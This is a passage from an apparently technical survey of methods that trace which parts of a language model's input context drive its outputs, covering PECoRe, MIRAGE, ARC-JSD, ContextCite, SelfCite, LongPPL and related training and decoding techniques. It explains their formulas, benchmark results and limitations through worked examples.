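For step 5, the researchers mainly used gradients. A word's gradient measures how quickly a quantity, such as the gap between two probabilities, changes when the vector representing that word changes slightly. Each word's score is the length of its gradient, which is never negative, so a word that favours *ils* can score as high as one that favours *elles*.

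For step 3, they compared four scores. The first was the KL divergence between the two predictions. The next two, the log-ratio log(*P*/*Q*) and the likelihood ratio *P*/(*P* + *Q*), use only the probability of the translated word, which is *P* with the earlier text and *Q* without it. The likelihood ratio for "barn" is 0.875. Both scores depend only on *P*/*Q*, so they rank words in the same order, but they can flag different words when the cut-off depends on the average score. The fourth, context saliency, is the share of the model's total sensitivity that belongs to the earlier text. It performed poorly, so a prediction's overall sensitivity to the context is a poor indicator of whether the context changed it.

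### Where the log-ratio comes from

Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, introduced conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI). It measures how much the surrounding sentences reduce a model's average loss on a set of translations:

$$\text{CXMI} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{q(y_i \mid x_i, C_i)}{q(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

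Here $x_i$ is a source sentence, $y_i$ its translation, $C_i$ the surrounding sentences and *q* the model's probability. The researchers use the same model for both probabilities, because a difference between two models' probabilities could come from their design or training rather than from the context. They train it with varying amounts of context so it can translate from either input.

In English–German translation, the first sentence of context gave the largest gain. Further sentences added less, and sometimes reduced the benefit. The researchers compared CXMI with whether a model chose the right translation only when it had the context. The correlations were 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French. These correlations are modest, perhaps because a yes-or-no test misses cases where context made the right word more probable without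 changing the model's choice.

CXMI is an average, so it cannot show which words needed the context. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies the log-ratio to single sentences and words, which gives the pointwise version, P-CXMI. For a word, P-CXMI is the LSD with a short input that always includes the sentence being translated. High-scoring words in TED talks translated from English into 14 languages included pronouns, formal and informal forms of "you", and verb forms that English does not distinguish. Others supplied words that the English left out. For example, "I don't" needs a full verb in Turkish, and only the previous sentence shows that the verb is "know". The formula in the PECoRe paper has the opposite sign, so helpful context gives a negative score there.

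### How well the cues match human judgement

PECoRe has 650 annotated examples, of which 250 come from film and television subtitles and 400 are handwritten. Two annotators marked the cues in the handwritten examples, and their marks overlapped by 97 per cent for pronouns and 90 per cent for ambiguous words.

Sarti and colleagues first tested the tracing stage on words that people had marked as context-dependent. Cues were easier to find when the model received only the earlier English sentences than when it also received their French translations. Agreement with the annotators fell when they started from automatically flagged words instead, because errors in the first stage carry over to the second. It fell most for a method that used the attention weights of the single head that had best matched the annotations. Gradients were more robust, but the results varied widely between examples.

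### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many question-answering programs first search for relevant documents and then have a model answer from them. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapt PECoRe to this task under the name MIRAGE. The first stage compares the model's predictions with all the documents and with none. The second scores each word *j* in the documents:

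$$a_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_j}\big(P(\text{chosen word}) - P(\text{alternative})\big) \right\rVert$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of word *j*, and the alternative is the word the model would have chosen without the documents. Both probabilities come from the run with all the documents. MIRAGE keeps the three highest-scoring words or the top 5 per cent, and cites the documents that contain them.

The researchers tested it on short answers in five languages, for which people had judged whether each document supported the answer. They compared it with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another:

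| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Entailment model, original languages | 68.0% |
| Entailment model, texts translated into English | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, flagging cut-off based on each answer's own scores | 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, cut-off calibrated on 142 labelled examples | 86.7% |

MIRAGE comes close to or slightly exceeds the entailment model, and it doesn't need a second model of 11 billion parameters or a translation program. Both MIRAGE results use the top 5 per cent of words.

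For longer answers, the researchers compared MIRAGE with asking the model to cite its own sources. They used an entailment model to score citation F1, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the citations. With MIRAGE, the score rose from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr 7B but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2 7B. When asked to cite their sources, the two models left more than half of their sentences uncited.

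MIRAGE needs two ordinary passes through the model and one gradient calculation for each flagged word. The gradient calculations require access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work on closed models.

### Removing one sentence at a time

A simpler approach is to delete each sentence in turn and measure how the predictions for the original answer change. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, do this with a method called ARC-JSD. For each removed sentence $c_i$, they add up the Jensen-Shannon divergences at every token of the answer:

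$$\text{score}(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\text{JS}\left(P_j,\; P_j^{(-i)}\right)$$

$P_j$ is the next-token distribution at position *j* of the answer given the whole context, and $P_j^{(-i)}$ is the distribution with sentence *i* removed. The question and the earlier answer tokens stay in the input. The method selects the sentence with the highest score.

Suppose the context has three sentences, the question is "Where is the key?" and the model answers "In the barn". To simplify the arithmetic, the example treats all other tokens at each position as a single alternative:

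| Sentence removed | Probability of "In" | Probability of "the" | Probability of "barn" | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| "Mara hid the key in the barn." | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.010 + 0 + 0.275 = 0.285 |
| "The barn stands behind the mill." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 + 0 + 0.010 = 0.010 |
| "It rained all night." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The first sentence has the highest score, and almost all of it comes from the word "barn". Similarly, when a model answered "A mosquito has two wings", the token "two" contributed most to the top sentence's score.

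Adding up token scores can mislead in long answers. A sentence that slightly affected the style of an answer, changing the probability of 30 tokens from 0.9 to 0.8, would score higher than the sentence that decides where the key is, so it is better to score each statement in a long answer separately.

The published example scores do not fit the formula. One sentence scores 41.86 for the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre." Each token can add at most 1 bit, and the answer has 22 characters, so the score could not exceed 22 even if every character were a separate token. The software may rescale the divergences. Running the code on an example with a known score would help establish whether a cut-off from the paper can be reused.

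### Accuracy and cost

Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on three question-answering collections, using Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters:

| Collection | Questions | Average sentences in the context |
|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 440 | 4.8 |
| HotpotQA | 1,000 | 51.1 |
| MuSiQue | 1,000 | 93.6 |

A result counted as correct if the highest-scoring sentence was one that the dataset lists as evidence. On MuSiQue, ARC-JSD was about 10.7 per cent more accurate on average than the comparison methods, which included MIRAGE. However, questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue usually need evidence from several places, and this test checks only the highest-scoring sentence.

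The method also did better on MuSiQue with the Jensen-Shannon divergence than with KL divergence or total variation. The researchers suggest that total variation is too coarse because it treats a 5 per cent shift in probability among unlikely words the same as a 5 per cent loss from the most likely word. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives extra weight to words that had almost no probability before, so its advantage probably has another cause.

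ARC-JSD needs one pass with the full context and one for each removed sentence, or about 95 passes for an average MuSiQue question. A report of 5,000 sentences would need 5,001 passes, each over almost the whole report. Removing whole chapters first, then searching only the chapters whose removal changes the prediction, would take fewer passes but would miss a fact that appears in two chapters.

### Which parts of the model respond

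In the same study, the researchers looked for the components of the model whose outputs change most when the top sentence is removed. They used the logit lens, which converts a component's output into next-token probabilities as if the model ended there, and compared these probabilities with and without the sentence.

The attention heads that changed most were mainly in the higher layers. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately, changed most in the middle and higher layers. This seems to conflict with Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's finding that the upper layers need little from earlier tokens. One possible explanation is that the information arrives in lower layers and becomes readable as words only near the last layer.

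The checks on these components give mixed support. Disabling the ten highest-scoring heads changed the predictions by an average of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads, but the random results had a standard deviation of 0.76. The researchers also compared the layer ranking with a second one based on how far each layer moves the prediction towards the answer. They correlated each ranking with an average of the two, which guarantees some agreement. They report correlations of 6.65 to 8.06, but a correlation cannot exceed 1, so the decimal points are probably misplaced.

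In a more encouraging practical test, weakening the five top-ranked heads and feed-forward blocks when they did not help the answer cut the share of answers that contradicted the evidence from 13.4 to 8.2 per cent. Weakening random components cut it only to 12.7 per cent. The test had 200 questions, so the larger reduction amounts to about ten answers.

### Removing random sets of sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sentences at once:

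1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal probability.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability *p* of the original answer.
3. Repeat with new random selections, at least 32 times in their experiments.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the results from the sentences kept:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence *i* was kept and 0 if not, and *b* is a constant. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score. The left-hand side is the logit of *p*, which suits a sum better than *p* itself because the logit has no upper or lower limit.

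The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it makes 32 runs enough for a much longer text. In one example, the context had 98 sentences about Antarctica, and the answer depended mainly on two of them. The effect of removing both was almost equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, as the formula assumes.

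To evaluate the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, semantic similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so they are not a reliable substitute.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite with 32 runs takes less computation than ARC-JSD for texts with more than 32 sentences. They found ContextCite less accurate, but they judged accuracy against the listed evidence, whereas ContextCite's own evaluation measures what the model relied on.

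The scores can also help detect errors and attacks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the top sources for its answers and asked it whether the answers were correct. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the whole context. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the text, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95 per cent of the time.

### Testing whether a citation is necessary and sufficient

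When a model writes its own citations, one can check each of them without searching the whole context. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use two scores for a statement *r* that cites a set of sentences *E* from the context *C*:

$$\text{drop} = \log P(r \mid C) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C)$$

The drop is large if the statement becomes much less probable without the cited sentences, which suggests that they are necessary. The hold is near zero or positive if the statement remains as probable with those sentences alone, which suggests that they are sufficient. When the two are added, log *P*(*r* | *C*) cancels out:

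$$\text{reward} = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The reward therefore needs only two runs, one with the cited sentences alone and one with everything else. For each statement, the researchers sampled ten possible citations, of which about five were different on average, and chose the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model to prefer the chosen citations to its original ones. These are the results on LongBench-Cite, a set of long-document tasks:

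| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 |
| Model's original citations | 73.8 |
| Choosing by reward | 77.5 |
| Training only | 77.9 |
| Training, then choosing by reward | 79.1 |

GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement. The ContextCite result comes from a different model, so the gap reflects more than the difference in attribution methods.

The two scores work better together. On HotpotQA, choosing citations by the drop alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, choosing by the hold alone raised it to 67.0, and using both raised it to 68.8. Always choosing the longest citation gave 65.1, so length explains little of the gain. But when the researchers trained the model on preferred and rejected citations without balancing their lengths, it learned to cite too much, and F1 fell to 60.5.

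### Duplicated and jointly needed evidence

Suppose the model gives "barn" a probability of 0.9 when it has enough information and 0.1 otherwise. In one version of the story, two sentences each say that the key is in the barn. In another, the first sentence says that the key is in the oldest building, and the second says that the oldest building is the barn.

| Sentences kept | Probability of "barn", duplicated fact | Probability of "barn", both sentences needed |
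|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only one | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The methods give these scores for the word "barn", using natural logarithms. The ContextCite weights are calculated as if every combination occurred equally often, without the LASSO penalty.

| Score | Duplicated fact | Both sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-JSD, each sentence | 0 | 0.37 |
| ContextCite, each sentence | 2.20 | 2.20 |
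| SelfCite, one sentence cited | drop 0, hold 0 | drop 2.20, hold −2.20 |
| SelfCite, both sentences cited | drop 2.20, hold 0 | drop 2.20, hold 0 |

ARC-JSD misses a duplicated fact because removing one copy leaves the other in the context. When two sentences are both necessary, it gives each a high score, but selecting only the top sentence leaves out half of the evidence.

ContextCite finds both sentences in each version, because some of its random selections remove both. But the weights are the same in the two versions, so they don't show whether either sentence is enough on its own or both are needed. The method also becomes less sensitive as the number of copies grows. With five copies, only one random selection in 32 removes them all, and more than a third of analyses with 32 runs would never remove all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the fitted formula on extra removals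 before trusting its weights.

SelfCite's reward is 2.20 for citing both sentences and zero for citing one, whether the sentences duplicate a fact or are both needed. The separate scores show that one sentence is sufficient but not necessary when the fact is duplicated, and necessary but not sufficient when both are needed. SelfCite compares only citations that the model proposes, so it cannot find a pair the model never suggests. Its reward is also higher for citing every copy of a duplicated fact, although one would be enough for a reader.

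PECoRe and MIRAGE flag "barn" in both versions because their first stage removes the whole context. Their second stage may give low gradients to duplicated sentences, since a small change to one copy has little effect on the prediction while the other is present. But MIRAGE selects the highest-scoring words even if their scores are low, so it may still find the copies.

Testing every combination of sentences would show which ones the prediction depends on, but 94 sentences have about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> combinations. A workable compromise is to search for sentences that repeat the same fact and remove them together, as Yuan and colleagues did in *One Fact, Many Places*.

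Removal methods have two other problems even when no fact is repeated. Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. An earlier statement in an answer can also provide the evidence for a later one. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second statement may show no dependence on the document, because the model can calculate the age from the first.

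### Faithful explanations and faithful answers

Suppose that, in the version of the story where Mara moves the key to the house, the model answers "barn" and cites the sentence about the barn. If removing that sentence makes "barn" much less probable, the citation is a faithful explanation of the answer, because it identifies text the model relied on. But the answer is not faithful to the story, which puts the key in the house.

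People may also find the citation plausible, especially if they check only the cited sentence. Sarti and colleagues point out that a plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful, because an accurate account of how a model works may not match human intuition.

Context causes similar errors in some of their translations. In one, a "mob of market women" forces the King and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The model refers to the royal pair as *elles*, although French uses *ils* for a mixed group, and PECoRe traces the mistake to the market women. In another, the model writes a sports score of 26-00 as "26:00", and PECoRe traces the colon to the time "10:00" in an earlier sentence.

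Cohen-Wang and colleagues call attribution contributive if it identifies the text that caused a statement, and corroborative if it identifies text that supports the statement. If a model makes a statement because it misread a sentence, contributive attribution should point to that sentence, while corroborative attribution may find no supporting text.

Most evaluations in this area measure whether the identified text supports the answer, not whether the model relied on it. The labels used to test ARC-JSD and MIRAGE identify relevant or supporting text, and GPT-4o judged SelfCite's citations by the same standard. A method would therefore score lower for correctly showing that a model had relied on the wrong sentence. ContextCite's removal test measures reliance more directly, but it doesn't check whether the answer is true.

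The two are easy to confuse in an example from Qi and colleagues. A model generated the claim that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. According to the document, entering the code stops the siren after an accidental alarm. The entailment model classified the document as supporting the claim, while MIRAGE cited nothing. The researchers count MIRAGE's result as correct because the document does not support the claim. But the model may have wrongly derived the claim from that document, in which case a contributive method should have cited it. Removing the document and measuring the claim's probability again would help determine whether the model used it.

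### When a low score suggests memory

A model may have learned a fact in training. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France, removing that statement will hardly change the model's answer to a question about the capital. Li and colleagues suggest that when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, a program should report that the answer used no evidence from the documents, instead of citing the highest-scoring sentence.

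That is safer than forcing a citation, but low scores do not prove that the model answered from memory. The document may state the fact twice, or the question or an earlier part of the answer may already contain it. The model may also have made a lucky guess, or it may have both remembered the fact and read it in the document, when either would have been enough.

If the model still makes the prediction after all the documents are removed at once, it isn't copying the fact from elsewhere in them. A further test is to change the fact everywhere it appears in the documents, for example by moving Mara's key to the mill. If the text now names Lyon as the capital of France and the model still answers "Paris", it is probably relying on what it learned in training.

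A low score also does not make a citation useless. The document may still support the claim, and a reader can check it there. A program that checks citations could therefore test support and reliance separately:

| | The document supports the claim | The document does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing it makes the claim much less probable** | The model probably used the document correctly | The model probably misread the document |
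| **Removing it changes little** | The model may have used memory or another copy of the fact | The claim may come from memory, a guess or another document |

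## Using the scores in evaluation, training and text generation

Researchers compare full and truncated inputs to choose test tokens, weight tokens in training, and adjust a model's predictions while it generates text.

### Perplexity on the flagged tokens only

To test the case for scoring only some of the tokens, Fang and colleagues gave two models LongEval records of increasing length and calculated perplexity separately for the digits of the answer and for the rest of the response:

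| Model | Length of prompt | Accuracy | Perplexity on the answer | Perplexity on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 2,000 tokens | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B | 28,000 tokens | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B | 2,000 tokens | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B | 3,000 tokens | 34% | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| CLEX-7B | 4,000 tokens | 84% | 1.23 | 2.17 |
| CLEX-7B | 28,000 tokens | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

CLEX-7B did unusually badly at 3,000 tokens and recovered at 4,000. Its perplexity on the answer rose at 3,000 and fell at 4,000, while its perplexity on the rest of the response hardly changed.

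Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so LongPPL uses the tokens whose LSD and LCL both exceed their cut-offs according to an evaluator model. It is the tested model's full-context perplexity on this set of tokens, *F*:

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A model that gave every flagged token a probability of 0.7, as "barn" has with Mara's full story, would have a LongPPL of 1.43. If it gave each a probability of 0.1, its LongPPL would be 10. The tested model never receives the short window, so LongPPL measures how well it predicts these tokens, not how much its predictions change when the distant context is removed.

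Fang and colleagues also compared LongPPL with two measures that use all the tokens, using the same nine models and three benchmarks as in their test of cut-offs. They used 50 documents from GovReport, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the evaluator. As before, a correlation near −1 is best.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, weighted by how much they gain from the full context | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
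| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The paper also reports a correlation of −0.18 between ordinary perplexity and LongBench, which would not change the conclusion. CLEX-7B, for example, has the second-lowest ordinary perplexity of the nine models but the highest LongPPL.

The LongBench correlations are based on only nine models. If these were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.99 to −0.82 for LongPPL and from −0.72 to 0.60 for ordinary perplexity. The intervals do not overlap, so LongPPL's advantage is probably real, but the exact value of its correlation, −0.96, is uncertain. The models are also not independent, since at least three belong to the Mistral family.

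LongPPL's advantage also depends on which tokens are selected. It largely disappeared in the earlier tests that dropped the likelihood condition (a correlation of −0.34 with LongBench) or let each model choose its own tokens.

The choice of evaluator also affects the ranking of similar models. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the evaluator, Mistral-7B scores better than Qwen2-7B (2.68 against 2.99, where lower is better). With Mistral Large 2, the order reverses, with Mistral-7B at 3.49 and Qwen2-7B at 2.73. Neither evaluator gives the better score to the model from its own family, but a small difference in LongPPL is not enough to rank two models. The correlations remained strong with both Mistral Large 2 (−0.79 to −0.96) and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B (−0.89 to −0.96).

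### A weakness that LongPPL shares with perplexity

Averaging over fewer tokens does not solve every problem with perplexity. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study both the averaging and the formula.

Veličković and colleagues' argument about averaging concerns copying strings of 0s and 1s. They prove that if a transformer of a common type can copy some endless string with near certainty at every length, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly although its average loss on them is close to zero. In their experiment with Gemma 3 4B, one string contained only 0s and the other ended in a 1. As the strings grew, the model became less likely to copy the final 1, yet its perplexity on the two strings converged. They accept that LongPPL might avoid this problem because it averages over far fewer tokens.

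They also object that perplexity mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose that two models answer yes-or-no questions:

| Model | Correct answers | Probability given to the chosen answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.99 | 2.53 |
| B | 70% | 0.70 | 1.84 |

Model A is right more often, but its overconfident mistakes give it the higher perplexity. LongPPL uses the same formula, so it has the same weakness on the tokens it selects. An evaluation could also report how often the tested model's most probable token is correct at those positions.

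### Measuring progress in training

Qiao and colleagues used LongPPL to study how much models gain from continued training on long texts after initial training on short ones. They trained models of five sizes with 109 combinations of model size and amounts of text, and fitted this formula:

$$\log(\text{LongPPL}) = C + k_1 N^{-\alpha} + k_2 S^{-\beta} + k_3 L^{-\gamma}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. *S* and *L* are the numbers of tokens in the short-text and long-text stages, and the fit determines the other seven values. A formula fitted to the four smaller model sizes predicted log(LongPPL) for the largest (821 million parameters) with an average error of 1.7 per cent.

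The formula is reliable only near the range of the experiments. Its constant *C* is negative, so with enough training text it predicts a LongPPL below 1, which is impossible. For a model with 10 billion parameters, this would happen at about 11 trillion tokens in each stage. When the researchers required *C* to be zero or more, the average error for the largest model rose to 9.1 per cent.

As the largest model continued training to about 100 billion tokens of long text, its LongPPL kept falling. Its retrieval on RULER also improved. The score for finding several values filed under one label rose from 10 to 29 per cent, and the score for looking up several labels at once rose from 19 to 45 per cent. But scores on tasks that required following a chain of variables or finding the most common words stayed near the bottom of the scale.

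A model that improves at predicting text in general will also improve on the flagged tokens. As a control, Qiao and colleagues calculated ShortPPL, the perplexity on tokens that the evaluator predicted better from the last 4,096 tokens than from the full context. On a logarithmic scale, LongPPL fell 3.35 times as fast as ShortPPL early in the run and 2.22 times as fast at the end, for the same proportional increase in training text. Long-text training apparently helped most on tokens that depend on distant text, but ShortPPL improved too, so not all of the fall in LongPPL reflects better use of distant text.

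A lower LongPPL also does not guarantee a better model after instruction tuning. Averaging the parameters of the four most recent checkpoints lowered LongPPL from 2.31 to 2.24 and raised the RULER score by 1.2 points. After instruction tuning on 4.2 billion tokens, however, models that started from the averaged checkpoints scored 27.8 on four long-text benchmarks, compared with 28.0 for models that started from the unaveraged ones.

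### Comparing ways to train hybrid models

Shen and colleagues used LongPPL to test a change in how they train hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers. They found that the recurrent layers tend to learn retrieval first, which leaves the attention layers with less to learn. Their remedy is to freeze the recurrent layers, so that their parameters do not change, for about the first eleventh of training. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary training and then of training with this early freeze:

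| Model | Average training loss | LongPPL | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million parameters | 3.590 → 3.570 | 258.5 → 108.6 | 2.8% → 8.8% |
| 510 million parameters | 3.055 → 3.046 | 14.6 → 9.2 | 25.3% → 29.4% |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.874 → 2.868 | 7.7 → 6.5 | 32.8% → 36.0% |
| 400 million parameters, different recurrent layers | 3.195 → 3.162 | 152.8 → 11.8 | 12.3% → 25.4% |

For the largest model, average loss fell by the equivalent of only a 0.6 per cent drop in ordinary perplexity, while LongPPL fell by 15 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the loss might have dismissed the method. Scores on RULER, which does not use the flags, also improved at every size.

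The size of the LongPPL gains is less certain than their direction. The test used fewer than 4,000 flagged tokens, so a few documents with many of them could strongly affect the result. The researchers also trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens but allowed test documents of up to 32,768, so some of the difference may come from how well the models handle texts longer than those they were trained on.

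### Giving long-context tokens more weight in training

Instead of weighting every token's loss equally, LongCE, the training method from Fang and colleagues, multiplies each loss by the ratio of the token's full-context probability to its short-window probability, up to a limit of 5:

$$\text{LongCE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log P(x_i), \qquad w_i = \min\left(\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},\, 5\right)$$

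LongCE computes the probabilities for both the full and truncated inputs with the model being trained, so it needs no separate evaluator, and the weights change as the model learns. It does not use the likelihood condition, so a token that the distant text makes five times as probable gets the maximum weight even if it remains very improbable.

The researchers extended models to 32,000 tokens of context and compared LongCE with ordinary training after 200 steps:

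| Model and training text | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, books | 26.9 → 28.2 | 24 → 46 | 42.7 → 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, books, different position method | 25.4 → 25.8 | 26 → 42 | 35.7 → 36.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, research papers | 23.8 → 25.0 | 14 → 16 | 51.9 → 58.6 |
| Mistral-7B, research papers | 28.4 → 31.1 | 12 → 26 | 42.9 → 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, research papers | 28.2 → 28.9 | 14 → 18 | 52.3 → 62.5 |

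LongCE did better in every case at this point, although it was slightly behind on a few earlier measurements. Its largest gain was 22 points, on LongEval. All the LongEval scores are even numbers, which suggests the test had 50 questions. If so, a gain of 22 points means 11 more correct answers.

Gains on LongBench, which includes more realistic tasks, were much smaller. In the first experiment in the table, they came mainly from answering questions about documents, summarizing and retrieving items. Code completion scores did not change, and scores for learning from examples in the prompt fell slightly. On six tests with short inputs, the model averaged 36.9 after either LongCE or ordinary training, compared with 38.6 for the original model.

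The extra time that the short-window pass takes depends on the window length *K* and the stride *d* (the number of neighbouring tokens that share one starting point):

| Training method | Hours for 200 steps | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0 | 26.9 | 24 | 42.7 |
| LongCE, *K* = 4,000, *d* = 1,000 | 12.5 (+79%) | 28.2 | 46 | 49.7 |
| LongCE, *K* = 1,000, *d* = 1,000 | 10.0 (+43%) | 26.9 | 48 | 55.9 |
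| LongCE, *K* = 4,000, *d* = 4,000 | 9.5 (+36%) | 25.8 | 56 | 51.2 |
| LongCE, *K* = 4,000, *d* = 512 | 17.5 (+150%) | 27.3 | 60 | 54.4 |

Reducing *K* from 4,000 to 1,000 saved time and raised the scores on the two artificial benchmarks, LongEval and RULER, but removed the whole gain on LongBench. The fastest setting did worse on LongBench than ordinary training. A developer who tuned these settings only on the artificial benchmarks could therefore choose one that does not help with realistic tasks.

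LongCE takes longer per step, but it still scores higher than ordinary training in less total time. A hundred steps of LongCE with the default settings take about 6.3 hours, less than 200 steps of ordinary training. At that point, LongCE scores 46 on LongEval and 48.3 on RULER, compared with 24 and 42.7 for ordinary training. Its lead on LongBench is only 0.3 points.

### Four weighting schemes compared

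Helm and colleagues also weight tokens by comparing two predictions, but they use the absolute value of the log-ratio. A token counts as important if the two predictions differ in either direction:

| Actual next word | LongCE weight | Helm and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| barn | 5 | 1.95 |
| house | 1 | 0 |
| car | 0.14 | 1.95 |

LongCE gives "car" almost no weight because the full story made it less probable. Helm and colleagues instead emphasize it as "learnable", reasoning that a model should be able to predict a word at least as well with more text as with less.

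They tested two ways to turn the scores into weights. The graded version rescales the scores to average 1 and mixes them with equal weights:

$$w_i = \lambda + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{n\,s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here $s_i$ is the token's score and $\lambda$ is 0.75 in the main experiments. The selective version trains on only the highest-scoring 20 or 40 per cent of tokens.

They tried each version with the short-context prediction coming either from the model in training, with its input shortened, or from the unchanged original model. The table gives results for Llama-3 8B, which they extended from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of context by training on about 2 billion tokens of books. MMLU tests whether the model keeps its ability on short inputs.

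| Weights | Source of the short-context prediction | MMLU | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on long texts | | 62.3 | 38.2 | 77.9 |
| Equal | | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
| Selective (20%) | Model in training | 60.2 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Graded | Model in training | 62.9 | 45.1 | 90.1 |
| Selective (40%) | Original model | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Graded | Original model | 63.1 | 43.9 | 90.3 |

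Most of the improvement comes from training on long texts, with or without weighting. Weighting adds at most 2.1 points on LongBench and 0.5 on RULER, and one scheme does slightly worse than equal weights on LongBench. Differences this small could partly be due to chance variation between training runs.

The scheme with the best LongBench score loses 3.2 points on MMLU. When the model in training makes both predictions, the first 8,000 tokens of each text have the same context in both, so their scores are all zero and the selective version never trains on them. Using the original model for one of the predictions avoids this, because the two models' predictions differ even when the context is the same.

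That solution changes what the score measures. A token can score highly because the model has learned something since training began, even if distant text had no effect on the prediction. When Helm and colleagues extended a smaller model, Phi-2, from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, schemes that used the original model worked less well, perhaps because the two models had become too different.

The gains on RULER are also much smaller than those from LongCE. Equal weights already brought Llama-3 8B to almost 90, leaving little room for improvement, while Llama-2-7B reached only 42.7 after 200 steps, or about 420 million tokens. Perhaps weighting helps a model learn faster early on but matters less after longer training. The base models and weighting formulas also differed, so these two studies are not enough to establish the cause.

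### Boosting the words that distant text favours

The same comparison can change what a model writes, without any further training. Malkin, Wang and Jojic (2022), in *Coherence Boosting*, combine the full-context distribution *P* with the short-window distribution *Q* at every token:

$$P'(t) \propto P(t)^{1+\alpha}\,Q(t)^{-\alpha} = P(t)\left(\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results to sum to one. The formula raises the probability of words that the full context made more probable and lowers it for words that context made less probable. *α* controls the strength of the effect, and *α* = 0 leaves the prediction unchanged.

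Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, applies the same idea to questions about a supplied document:

$$y_i \sim \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_i \mid c, q, y_{<i}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})\big]$$

Here *c* is the document, *q* the question and $y_{<i}$ the answer so far. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. The arithmetic is the same as in coherence boosting, but the shortened input leaves out the document instead of keeping a fixed number of recent tokens. The aim is to make the model rely on the document instead of what it learned in training. (Vakilian and colleagues cite this method as "Duh et al.", after the editors of the conference proceedings.)

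In Mara's story, with *α* = 0.5, "barn" rises from 0.7 to 0.89, "house" falls from 0.2 to 0.10 and "car" falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Because the formula uses a ratio, it can also promote very improbable words. If a token's probability is one in a million with the truncated input and one in a thousand with the full input, the formula multiplies the latter by about 32 before rescaling.

### Boosting only some words

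TaBoo, short for "targeted boosting", is an alternative from Vakilian and colleagues that leaves some predictions unchanged and uses differences instead of ratios:

1. Calculate the LSDS. If it is 0.1225 or less, sample the next token as usual.
2. Otherwise, find every token whose probability is at least 0.05 higher with the full context than with the last 32 tokens. Both distributions are nucleus-filtered.
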